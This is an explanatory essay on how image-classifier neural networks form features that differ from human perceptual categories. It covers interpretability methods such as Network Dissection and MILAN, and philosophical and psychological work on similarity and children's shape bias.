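# Why neural network representations differ from human perceptual categories

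## Grey spirals, legs and what a network represents

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "snail" or "dining table". Most current classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers that no engineer sets by hand. The researcher Chris Olah explains in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that nobody knows how to write a program directly that classifies images. People can instead train a network to do it, and during training the network comes to sort pictures by patterns that nobody chose for it. Only some of these patterns match the way people divide up what they see, which is one reason classifiers make mistakes that their users find strange.

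People see a ram, a snail shell and a coil of wire as three kinds of thing. A hypothetical network might have a component that responds strongly to all three because it detects grey spirals, including the ram's horns, although people have no everyday category of grey spirals. A network might also lack a category that people use. People easily see legs on a cat, a horse and a table, but a second hypothetical network could label all three correctly without representing legs in general. It might have one component for furry cat legs and another for the posts under a table top, and recognize the horse by its head and coat.

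There are two kinds of mismatch: a network feature for which people have no category, and a human category that a network splits into pieces or merges with unrelated things. Grey spirals and legs are hypothetical examples of these, but both are plausible. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists spirals among the shapes that parts of one well-studied network, InceptionV1, build out of curves. It also describes a part of the network that responds to cat legs, cat faces and the fronts of cars.

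### From pixels to activations

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue). A network passes these numbers through a series of layers, and each layer consists of units, or artificial neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and in the commonest simple design replaces a negative total with zero:

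a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and a is the unit's activation, the number it gives for these inputs. Training sets the weights and constants.

In a convolutional network, the standard design for images through most of the 2010s, a unit in an early layer responds to only a small patch of the image. The same set of weights, known as a filter, slides across the whole picture and gives an activation at every position. (Researchers often use "unit" for the whole set of activations that one filter produces, also known as a channel.) *Noticing a Pattern* (2020) explains that the activation is large where the image matches the filter and weak where it does not. For example, a filter might have three rows and three columns, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Each weight is multiplied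 by the brightness of the pixel beneath it, and the results are added. The sum is 3 for a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, and 0 for an evenly lit patch. A patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right gives −3, which the network changes to 0. The filter therefore crudely detects vertical edges that are brighter on the right.

Later layers apply the same operation to the activations of earlier ones, and so respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Olah and colleagues found that a car detector in InceptionV1 uses earlier window and wheel detectors, and responds to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. The last layer gives one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. During training, a loss function turns the errors in these answers into a single number, and gradient descent shifts every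 weight slightly in the direction that should reduce that number. Neither step specifies which features, such as horns or legs, the network should use.

Many classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs from Flickr and search engines, labelled with categories from WordNet, a database of English words. The most widely used version has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. The classes include "ram", "snail" and "coil, spiral, volute, whorl, helix", so a unit that responds to grey spirals could contribute to at least three labels if other units helped distinguish them. The classes also include "car wheel", but none is for legs.

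The other main design is the vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and keeps a separate list of activations for each. At every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each patch take in information from any other patch, whereas a unit in an early convolutional layer receives information only from a small area of the picture.

### Features, directions and distances

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The simplest case is one unit whose activation rises and falls with the property, but a network can also spread a property over many units. Olah and colleagues therefore define features as directions. A direction is a list of weights v, one for each unit in a layer, and the strength of the feature for an image x is the weighted sum of the activations:

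f(x) = v₁a₁(x) + v₂a₂(x) + … + vₙaₙ(x)

A single unit is the special case in which one of the v's is 1 and the rest are 0. In the legs example, a search through the units one at a time could find nothing for legs, but the network might still have a leg feature along a direction that combines several units.

Researchers disagree about how often single units carry recognisable properties. Olah and colleagues, who say they have spent thousands of hours studying neurons, think the typical unit is understandable. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds the evidence for this very weak and sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must activate when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering it must change what the network can do with the concept. A unit that activates for legs but has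 no effect on any of the network's answers would meet only the first condition.

The representation of an image, at a given layer, is the full list of activations there. Treat each activation as a coordinate and the list becomes a point, in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. Images that produce similar activations lie close together, so distance in this space stands for dissimilarity. A toy layer with only two units is enough to show how this can go against human judgement:

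| Image | Grey-spiral unit | Fleece unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ram | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Snail | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ewe without horns | 0 | 0.8 |

In this layer, the ram lies 0.8 from the snail, its nearest neighbour, and 0.9 from the ewe, although most people would group the two sheep together. The next layer can still label all three correctly, because the ram has both a spiral and fleece, the snail has only a spiral, and the ewe has only fleece.

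### Perceptual categories and their levels

A perceptual category is a grouping that people make readily when they look at things, such as dog, leg or wheel. The term is narrower than "concept". In *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, Mueller (2020) reviews the psychology of classification and points out that people also form categories on the spot ("things to take on a camping trip") and by theory, as when they class a dolphin as a mammal rather than a fish. We shouldn't expect a network to find those groupings in pixels, and we would learn little about its vision if it failed to.

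Perceptual categories also vary in how general they are. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued in 1976 that people prefer a middle level, which they named the basic level. "Dog" is at the basic level, "poodle" is at the narrower, subordinate level, and "animal" is at the wider, superordinate level. Mueller gives the example of a hand tool that people ordinarily call "pliers" rather than "tool" or "needlenose pliers".

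ImageNet's classes mix levels of specificity. They include 118 breeds of dog, among them toy, miniature and standard poodles, but no class for "dog". The food classes, such as pizza and bagel, are near the basic level. A classifier with these labels has to name a breed for every dog, and Mueller notes that an answer such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever" for an unfamiliar dog suggests a precision that the system does not have. The mix of levels also complicates any comparison with people. A network that clearly separates toy poodles from miniature ones departs from what most people do at a glance, but it was trained to make that distinction, and its representations of all dogs may still lie together in one region of the space.

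### The two mismatches in real networks

The best-known feature without a ready human category is the high-low frequency detector. Olah and colleagues found units in the early layers of InceptionV1 that respond when one side of their patch of the image has fine, rapidly changing detail and the other side is smooth or blurred. These units help locate the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. The researchers had not expected them and at first found them confusing. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) contrasts them with curve detectors, which were unsurprising because neuroscientists had already found similar cells in the visual cortex of animals.

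*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examines a vision transformer from the DINO family, which learns from images without labels, and reports "Elsewhere" features. These activate across much of the picture except on the object itself, yet they vanish if someone removes the object. For a wide range of ImageNet classes, a feature of this kind is among the few most important. The paper interprets this as spatial reasoning equivalent to "not the object, but the object exists". It also seems possible that attention simply copies information about the object into patches that contain little else. On either reading, someone looking at a photograph of a dog would not group the lawn and sky into a category that depends on the dog's presence.

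Whether a feature is missing from human thought depends on what counts as a human concept. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. By that standard, high-low frequency contrast became a human concept when its discoverers described it, even though people still do not readily group what they see by it. A feature found in only one network can also be familiar to people. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searched for features that appeared in DINOv2 but not in the other networks it compared. It found some that anyone who has taken a drawing lesson would recognise, including features that follow converging perspective lines and others that respond to uphill slopes.

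InceptionV1 also splits the human category "dog head" between two sets of units, one for heads that face left and a mirrored set for heads that face right. Over three layers each set suppresses the other, and then the network combines them in units that respond to a dog head facing either way. A category that is split at one layer may therefore be whole at a later one, so a claim that a network "has no feature for legs" needs to specify the layer.

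*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found a similar dependence on depth in DINOv2. It used a sparse dictionary, a learned set of directions of which only a few are active for any image. At layer 24 of 40, most features responded either to a single class, which is narrower than most categories people use, or to many dissimilar classes, which span several of those categories. Later layers had more features that covered a coherent branch of the category tree, such as one that responded to both orcas and grey whales.

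Networks also develop some human groupings without being trained on them. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports that a convolutional network trained to name objects in ImageNet images can represent categories of colour.

### Label, evidence and arrangement

People discussing whether a network "sees like a person" often treat three questions as one: whether it labels images correctly, what evidence it uses, and how it arranges images internally.

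Agreement on labels is the weakest evidence that a network's categories resemble human ones, because people wrote the labels and the network is trained to match them. Mueller suspects that much of the resemblance between machine and human categories comes from training sets that people designed and owes little to the algorithms.

The same label can rest on different evidence. Freiesleben cites a network that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If the wolves in a collection of photographs stand in snow and the huskies do not, this network will score as well on further photographs from that collection as one that relies on the animals' faces. Telling the two networks apart requires a photograph that breaks this pattern, such as one of a husky in snow. The misleading evidence can also be part of the object itself. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*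 reports that classifiers can rely on surface texture where people rely on shape.

The arrangement of pictures in a layer can change even when the labels and the evidence behind them stay fixed. In the toy layer, if we double every activation of the fleece unit and halve the weights through which the next layer receives it, every score stays the same for every possible picture. The network therefore gives the same labels from the same evidence. But the ram is now 1.6 from the snail and still 0.9 from the ewe, so its nearest neighbour is the ewe instead of the snail. A comparison of distances therefore depends on the layer and on how the researcher scales the activations, and correct labels cannot determine its result, however many there are.

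In practice, the arrangements seem to differ from human ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reports a systematic misalignment across many vision models, and shows one model's representations as a flat map on which animals, food and furniture are mixed together. The map may mislead, because it reduces a space of many dimensions to two, and groups that overlap on it may be well apart in the full space. Stronger evidence from the same work is that people often agree with one another about which images belong together, while the models group them differently.

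An ordinary label such as "bird" doesn't indicate what else the picture resembles. Princeton University's *To See Like a Human* describes a 2019 experiment in which researchers trained classifiers on how confident people were in each category, so one picture might be labeled 95% deer and another half airplane and half bird. These networks captured the relationships between categories better than networks trained on a single correct label per picture.

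## How researchers find out what a unit responds to

A researcher can sometimes tell what a first-layer unit detects by reading its weights, as with the edge filter described earlier. Units in later layers apply their weights to the activations of other units, so their weights show little about which pictures will activate them. Researchers therefore usually give the network pictures, record a unit's activations, and look for a description that fits. Any claim that a network has a grey-spiral unit, or has no unit for legs, depends on how well that procedure works.

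### The strongest images, real and synthetic

The simplest experiment is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. Researchers can also highlight the region of each photograph where the activation was high. If the top photographs show a ram, a snail and a coil of wire, with a spiral highlighted in each, the obvious guess is that the unit responds to grey spirals.

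The images that activate a unit most may share more than one feature, though. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) gives the example of a unit whose top images show planes in the sky. The unit might detect planes, or only planes with sky around them. The result also depends on the image collection, because researchers can't find out that a unit responds to snails if the collection has no pictures of snails.

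Feature visualisation creates an image that activates a unit, without using photographs. Researchers typically start from random noise and calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation. They shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat until a pattern emerges. The calculation resembles gradient descent in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. If a unit detects planes and ignores the sky, the image should show a plane with no sky, which a set of photographs might never include. La Rosa and colleagues list several drawbacks of synthetic images: they can be too abstract to read, they capture only a few of the patterns that activate a unit, and two runs can produce different images for the same unit.

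### Several tests of one curve detector

Researchers have tested the curve detectors of InceptionV1 in unusual detail. One early layer contains ten of these units, each with a preferred orientation, and most of the work focused on one of them. Many of the photographs that activated it most were of clocks, so those images alone might have suggested that it detected clocks. Feature visualisation instead produced a curve every time, even when the researchers changed the procedure to reward variety among the images.

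This result covered only the most extreme activations, and the unit might have behaved differently at lower ones. The researchers therefore sampled photographs from the whole range of activations. The unit was active in only 11% of cases. Its highest activations came from clear curves at the preferred orientation, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. Before the network replaces negative totals with zero, straight lines tended to give totals near zero, and the most negative totals came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

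One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong orientation and unrelated images. His labels mostly matched the activations, but some pictures that he had not classed as curves had activated the unit. The team multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights connecting them to the unit to see which parts of each picture had contributed. Many of the pictures contained faint curves that he had missed. The contributions came from the curves in the pictures, which also answered the worry about clocks.

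In the hand-sorted images, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the unit's average activation. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. This is plausible given how faint the curves are, but some of the remaining activation could also come from a minor second function.

Photographs contain few clean curves, so the researchers drew some and varied one property at a time. Some drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The activation depended strongly on orientation and much less on colour and radius. Angles activated the unit more weakly than curves, and its activation rose as the researchers rounded the corners into arcs. When they rotated a picture, one unit's activation fell as another's rose, and the ten units together covered most orientations.

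The tests all indicate that the unit detects curves, but its responses do not quite match what people mean by "curve". Barely visible changes to a drawing could move its activation by several standard deviations. The synthetic images also showed short lines at right angles to the curve, and nobody has settled why these lines activate the unit. In the next layer, one apparent curve detector turned out to respond to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

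The researchers expected to spend a week on these ten units but spent months. A single layer can contain hundreds of units, so surveying a whole network requires a quicker method.

### Network Dissection

Network Dissection automates the comparison between units and human categories. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe the method and the dataset behind it, Broden. In most Broden pictures, an annotation marks the pixels that belong to each object or part. The labels include 584 objects, 234 parts, 47 textures and 11 colours, as well as scenes and materials. The procedure for one unit is as follows:

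1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask.
4. Overlay the mask on the annotations for each label, and compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the mask and the annotation divided by the number in either.
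5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

The pixel counts in step 4 are totals over many pictures. Suppose a small dataset has 1,000 pixels labeled "leg" (300 on cats and 700 on horses and people) and 5,000 pixels labeled "cat". The cat-leg unit from the earlier example has a mask of 400 pixels, with 240 on cat legs and 160 on the carpet.

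| Label | Pixels with the label | Also in the mask | In either | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leg | 1,000 | 240 | 1,160 | 0.21 |
| Cat | 5,000 | 240 | 5,160 | 0.05 |

Network Dissection would therefore label this unit "leg". The score is high by the method's standards, but the unit doesn't respond to any leg that isn't a cat's.

A cut-off of 0.04 is low enough to let weak matches through, but the strict threshold in step 2 also keeps scores down. If sky fills 10% of the pixels and the mask covers 0.5%, a mask that lies entirely on sky scores only 0.05. Even the examples chosen for display in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) include a house detector with an IoU of 0.14 and a dog detector with 0.21.

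There is better evidence that the labels reflect something about the units. Zhou and colleagues took one layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and replaced its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures contained exactly the same information, and after the researchers retrained the later layers, the network was about as accurate with the mixtures (51.7%) as with the original units (51.9%). But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If the scores were high only because the cut-off was lenient, the mixtures should have detected about as many concepts as the original units.

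### Scoring legs and grey spirals

Broden groups legs much as people do. Its creators merged labels that shared a word or a synonym and ignored positions such as "left" and "front". A pixel originally labelled "left front cat leg" therefore has the labels "cat" and "leg", along with "black" from automatic colour labelling. A unit that responded to legs in general would have a good chance of a high score.

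MIT CSAIL, where the method originated, has published scores for every unit in several networks. In the third convolutional layer of one network, 110 of 384 units pass the method's cut-off for counting as a detector. Among them, the best wheel detector scores 0.09 and the best head detector 0.06. "Leg" is the top label for only two units in the layer, which score 0.03 and 0.01 and miss the cut-off.

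This fits the hypothetical network with no general category of legs, but a later layer or a combination of units might still represent legs in general. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find such combinations because it scores each unit alone.

A grey-spiral unit would do worse, even if it worked perfectly. Broden has the colour "grey" and the texture "spiralled", but no label for the combination. Many grey pixels are on roads, walls and cloudy skies, so the unit's mask would cover very few of the pixels labelled "grey". It would also score poorly on "spiralled", because texture labels apply to whole pictures. The unit would lose points for every pixel around the spiral, as well as for every spiral that isn't grey. Responding to the ram's horns wouldn't raise this score, because the method computes texture scores only from pictures with texture labels, and an ordinary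 photograph of a ram has none.

In the published results for another network, one unit's top label is "grey" and another's is "spiralled", each with a score of 0.01. Nothing suggests that either unit detects grey spirals, but a unit that did could easily get a similar score, and a reader would think it had no clear function.

### Labels that claim too much

Network Dissection can also label a unit with a more sophisticated concept than the unit detects. In MIT CSAIL's results for the first layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, unit 58 has the label "sky" with an IoU of 0.06, which is above the cut-off. A first-layer filter covers too small a patch of the image to distinguish the sky from a painted wall by the horizon or the buildings below. The unit probably responds to a simple property of colour or brightness, and pixels with that property in Broden often belong to the sky.

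Human raters noticed this kind of error. Zhou and colleagues showed people the top image patches for a unit and asked whether a proposed description fitted most of them. The raters did not know whether a person or the algorithm had written the description. For the automatic labels, 71% of votes were favourable in the fifth layer of AlexNet, 37% in the first layer, and none for the two first-layer units in the object group. For descriptions written by people, 91% were favourable in the fifth layer and 82% in the first.

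Very common materials cause a similar problem. MIT CSAIL also published results for a network that appears to have been at a very early stage of training. In its fourth layer, 166 of 384 units pass the cut-off, and more than a dozen of them are labelled "grass" detectors, with scores of 0.10 to 0.14. A barely trained network seems unlikely to have so many units specific to grass. A unit that responds to any fine, busy texture would overlap with a lot of grass in a dataset full of lawns and fields.

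The label can also depend on the threshold. Zhou and colleagues describe two units that respond to paintings and to horses when the mask includes only their highest activations. With a looser threshold, the best label for both is the colour brown.

### Logical formulas

One way to describe a grey-spiral unit is to combine labels. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaces the single best label with a formula that combines labels using AND, OR and NOT. The search starts with single labels, tries adding every other label with each operator, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats.

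In a network that classifies scenes, "water" scores 0.14 as a description of what unit 483 responds to, and "water OR river" scores 0.15. The formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" scores 0.16, although the paper gives 0.13 elsewhere. People have no everyday word for water that isn't blue, but the description is easy to understand.

An experiment gives better evidence than the tiny gain in IoU. This unit contributes strongly to the label "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the network's label changed to "grotto". Several other networks trained on the same scenes made the same mistake, which suggests that the association comes from the training pictures.

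Longer formulas raised the average IoU score from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas with up to ten terms, but this does not show that the units detect coherent concepts. The search keeps the formula that scores best, so extra terms tend to raise the score whatever the unit does, and La Rosa and colleagues warn that length alone can inflate it.

Mu and Andreas therefore looked at the pictures for 128 randomly chosen units and judged whether each formula described a meaningful pattern. They classed 40 units (31%) as polysemantic, meaning that the units responded to at least some unrelated things. One such unit had the formula "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". Of the other 88 units, 50 had formulas that combined related words, such as "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower", and 10 had formulas that narrowed a category, as unit 483's does.

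The remaining 28 units are the most relevant to the comparison with human categories. The pictures each unit responds to share a visible property, even though its formula looks like a random list. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit that responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. A grey-spiral unit would probably get the same kind of formula, perhaps "sheep OR snail OR coil" if the dataset had all three labels. So a long formula can describe either a coherent visual pattern or a jumble of unrelated ones. Someone has to look at the pictures to tell which, and two people might not agree.

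An experiment can help here too. One unit that contributes to the label "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed to "clean room". Other networks didn't make this mistake. A person might notice that igloos and clean rooms share a property, such as being white, but the network's use of it still produced an absurd answer.

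### Descriptions in ordinary language

Later methods enlarge the vocabulary of concepts. The tool *CLIP dissect* accepts any text file with one concept per line, and its own lists draw on collections of 3,000 to 20,000 English words, among other sources. But the user still has to think of the right concept before the search begins.

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, had people describe units in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list of concepts. For each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, they showed three people the 15 images that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. The researchers then trained a system called MILAN to produce similar descriptions for new units.

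People often gave descriptions that were accurate but too general. For one unit they wrote about text, when it responded specifically to text on screens. MILAN corrects for this by choosing the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

Here E is the set of highlighted regions, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe those regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d regardless of the unit. The second term favours descriptions that people rarely use, which penalises vague ones that would fit almost anything.

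MILAN found units for "splashes of water" and for the top boundaries of horizontal objects, which someone listing concepts might not think to include. On four networks not used in its training, its descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 on a standard measure of text similarity to human descriptions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection and 0.01 to 0.03 for compositional formulas. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the formulas, since people don't write descriptions full of ORs. It also tests whether MILAN describes the same 15 images as a person would, and that description may not match what the unit does.

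Some of its errors were obvious. It labeled brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it omitted cupcakes from its description of a unit that responded to both cupcakes and dog faces.

Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions could help them change a network's behaviour. They trained a classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random class names. They used MILAN to identify 300 units that responded to text. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy on the test pictures from 58.8% to 63.7%. This is the kind of evidence Freiesleben's second condition requires, because removing the units changed what the network did.

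A more demanding check is to generate images from a description and test whether they have the predicted effect. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) does this for neurons in two visual areas of the macaque brain, V1 and the higher area V4, using short generated descriptions of what activates and what suppresses each neuron. In V4, images from the activating descriptions drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and images from the suppressing descriptions drove 97.6% below the 5th percentile. The figure for random images was about 10%. The work relies on "digital twins", computer models that predict a neuron's responses, so the results are presumably only as reliable as those models.

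This test detects an error that IoU misses. If a unit responds only to cat legs and its description is "legs", many of the generated pictures will show human or horse legs and won't activate it. The V4 descriptions combine form, colour and texture; "grey spirals" would be a description of this type. A feature that cuts across everyday categories may therefore be ordinary in an animal's visual system, and finding one in a network isn't enough to show that the network's vision is alien.

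### The limits of words and top images

All of these methods describe units in human words. Zhou and colleagues note that Broden would miss a unit for "the corner of a room", which people recognise easily but seldom name. If no label matches a unit well, the unit either falls below the cut-off and seems to detect nothing, or gets the nearest available label and seems more human than it is. So we can't use the proportion of labelled units to measure how many of a network's features match human categories.

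Open-ended descriptions reduce this problem because people can combine familiar words, as in "grey spirals". But the high-low frequency detectors of InceptionV1 would be much harder to describe. People who saw 15 highlighted patches for one of these detectors might well write "edges" or "blurry background", and a system trained on their descriptions would learn to do the same.

Most of the automated methods also look only at a unit's highest activations. This did little harm for the curve detector, because its weaker activations mostly came from weaker curves. La Rosa and colleagues found that many other units are less consistent. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges, from lowest to highest, and searched for a formula for each range. One unit responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels of activation. Mu and Andreas judged 31% of units to be polysemantic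 when they considered only the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues put the figure at about 85% after considering all five ranges, though they caution that such judgements are subjective.

In one network, 93% of the sampled units had formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey" in the lowest activation range. The method produces the same formulas for untrained networks, so they probably have no meaning. Yet the average IoU was 0.27 in this range and only 0.09 in the highest, because labels that cover most of a picture overlap with almost anything. The middle ranges are harder to dismiss, because their formulas were seldom of this kind and, in preliminary experiments, the network used several activation ranges to reach its decisions. A set of top images can therefore accurately show when a unit is most active and still leave out much of what it contributes to the network's answers.

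## Why no grouping of images is neutral, and where human groupings come from

Images alone don't determine which things are alike. The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed this in 1969 with the ugly duckling theorem, which he named after Hans Christian Andersen's story. If every possible grouping counts equally, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. A network layer that puts a ram next to a snail therefore isn't necessarily wrong, even though people see the ram as more like a ewe.

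### The ugly duckling theorem

Let a grouping of n distinct objects be any selection of them, including none and all. Each object is either in a grouping or not, so there are 2ⁿ possible groupings. A grouping that contains two particular objects can include or exclude each of the other n − 2, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² such groupings, whichever two objects we pick.

Two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D, have 2³ = 8 possible groupings: nothing, A, B, D, AB, AD, BD and ABD. The two swans are together in AB and ABD, swan A and the duckling in AD and ABD, and swan B and the duckling in BD and ABD. If a property is just the set of things that have it, every pair shares exactly two properties. Likewise, any two photographs in a collection of a thousand appear together in exactly a quarter of all possible groupings.

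The result also holds if we start from a description of each object. For example, we could describe the ram, the snail and the ewe in the earlier toy layer by whether each has a spiral and whether it has fleece. By combining these two properties with AND, OR and NOT, we can define 16 properties, including one that is always true and one that is always false. Any two of the animals agree on exactly 8 of the 16. One of the 16 is "a spiral or fleece, but not both", which the snail and the ewe have and the ram lacks. A network could easily compute this property, although it sounds contrived. One unit would subtract the fleece activation from the spiral activation, another would do the reverse, and a third would add the results.

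Similarity therefore requires some properties to count more than others.

### Goodman and Quine on similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same counting argument in his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", which appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). He rejects several definitions of similarity. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything else, and if they have to share every property, no two things are similar. Counting shared properties doesn't help, because every pair of things shares the same number.

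The remaining option is to give more weight to important properties, but Goodman objects that importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, an onlooker may compare suitcases by shape and colour, while the pilot compares them by weight and the passengers by destination. He also imagines three glasses containing water, hydrochloric acid and water dyed red. The two colourless liquids look most alike, but a thirsty person would group the plain water with the dyed water.

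In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a formula with room for these changes:

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A and B are the sets of features that matter for objects a and b, and f gives the total weight of a set. The three terms cover the features that both objects have, those that only a has and those that only b has, and θ, α and β set how much each term counts. Let θ be 1, and let α and β be ½. If a spiral has weight 2 and fleece has weight 1, the ram scores 1.5 with the snail and 0 with the ewe. If we swap the weights, the scores swap too. As the blog post *Similarity* (2010) points out, we get nothing out of the formula that we didn't put into it. In one respect, though, it describes people better than a simple distance, which is the same in both directions. People typically judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea, and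 the formula allows this when α and β differ.

W. V. Quine shared Goodman's doubts but thought no creature could learn without a sense of similarity. In "Natural Kinds", Quine (1969) discusses a puzzle of Goodman's about emeralds. A stone is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, yet we expect the emeralds found after that date to be green. Quine's intuitive answer is that green emeralds resemble one another more than a green one resembles a blue one. But he could find no definition of similarity that didn't depend on a notion of natural kinds, which he thought was no clearer.

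Quine kept the notion because of how animals learn. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If all stimuli were equally similar, he argues in a passage quoted in *How Quine Perceives Perceptual Similarity* (2020), any reward would strengthen the response to everything equally. He thought natural selection had probably produced this starting sense of similarity, since it leads to fairly successful predictions. In an extract in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that it changes as a person matures and that science eventually replaces it with other standards.

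### Are the contrived properties a cheat?

Excluding a property from the theorem's count means preferring some groupings over others, which is the bias that the theorem shows to be necessary. This answers the obvious objection that the theorem counts "a spiral or fleece, but not both" equally with "has fleece", even though real learners may never take the first property seriously.

The count doesn't show which properties are contrived, either, because what seems simple depends on which properties a learner starts with. Suppose a learner's two basic properties were "has a spiral" and "has exactly one of a spiral and fleece". The learner would then have to define "has fleece" as having exactly one of those two basic properties, so fleece would seem contrived.

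A better version of the objection is that some properties are more useful than others for predicting what else is true. If we know that an animal has fleece, we can guess what it eats and how its young feed, but knowing that it has "a spiral or fleece, but not both" supports no such guesses. This seems right, so although the theorem rules out a neutral grouping, some groupings are much better than others for a given purpose. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different learners will arrive at many of the same categories, relies on such regularities. But a shepherd and an image classifier predict different things, so the best weighting of properties for one may not suit the other.

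In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested how much the choice of grouping matters by training networks of the same design on the same ImageNet photographs and changing only the labels. For one set of labels, they took the activations of an existing network, found the directions along which the photographs varied most, and split the photographs at the median of each direction. Three splits gave eight broad classes. Networks trained on these classes arranged objects in a more human-like way than a network trained on the usual 1,000 classes did. The researchers also made labels by splitting the photographs based on raw pixels, which grouped them by properties such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these labels matched activity in higher visual areas of the brain less well than an untrained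 network did. Training a network to sort photographs by brightness doesn't produce a human-like arrangement, even though brightness is as real a property of a photograph as any other.

### What carries weight for people

People give a lot of weight to shape when they learn the names of things. In a 1988 experiment by the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones, a researcher showed young children a wooden object, called it a "dax", and then brought out seven others. Some had the same shape as the dax but a different size, some were made of cloth or sponge, and some matched its size and texture but not its shape. The researcher asked whether each one was a dax, or held up two and asked which one was. The children tended to choose objects with the same shape as the original, even if they differed in other ways.

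This preference applies mainly to solid objects. When young children learn a name for a substance that isn't solid, they tend to extend it to things made of the same material.

Learning words may teach children to attend to shape, because many early nouns, such as "cup", name things of similar shape. Nursery World's *Shape and the first hundred nouns* summarises a 2004 study in which Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith tested eight children every three weeks, starting when each child used fewer than 25 nouns. As the children learned more nouns, they paid more attention to shape in a task with invented words. They also began learning new nouns faster. The study included only eight children and didn't control how many nouns they learned, so it can't show which change caused the other.

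Young children seem to name objects more by shape than by use. Maugh (1998), in *Objects' Shape, Not Function, Found to Be Key in Early Language Development*, reports that children were more likely to use the word "comb" for a comb-shaped piece of paper than for a toy rake or a plastic fork, although the rake or fork could work as a comb. Use may still affect the categories indirectly, because an object's shape often limits what people can do with it. For example, a comb needs teeth and a cup needs a hollow.

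People also learn what belongs together by moving and handling things. In *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) quote a practical test for an object, "grab some and pull". Whatever comes with your hand is the object. People can also pick out objects by sight, using closed outlines, depth, and the way the parts of a thing keep their shape and colour as they move together. These cues can outweigh appearance. If a ball rolls behind a screen and something of a different colour comes out the other side at the right moment, people may still see a single object that has changed.

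A collection of still photographs contains much less of this evidence. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, nothing moves to show that the legs belong to the dog and the grass doesn't. Peters and Kriegeskorte argue that convolutional networks without feedback connections lack any concept of an object, partly because they can't use the preceding images to interpret the present one. That criticism doesn't apply in the same way to networks that learn from video.

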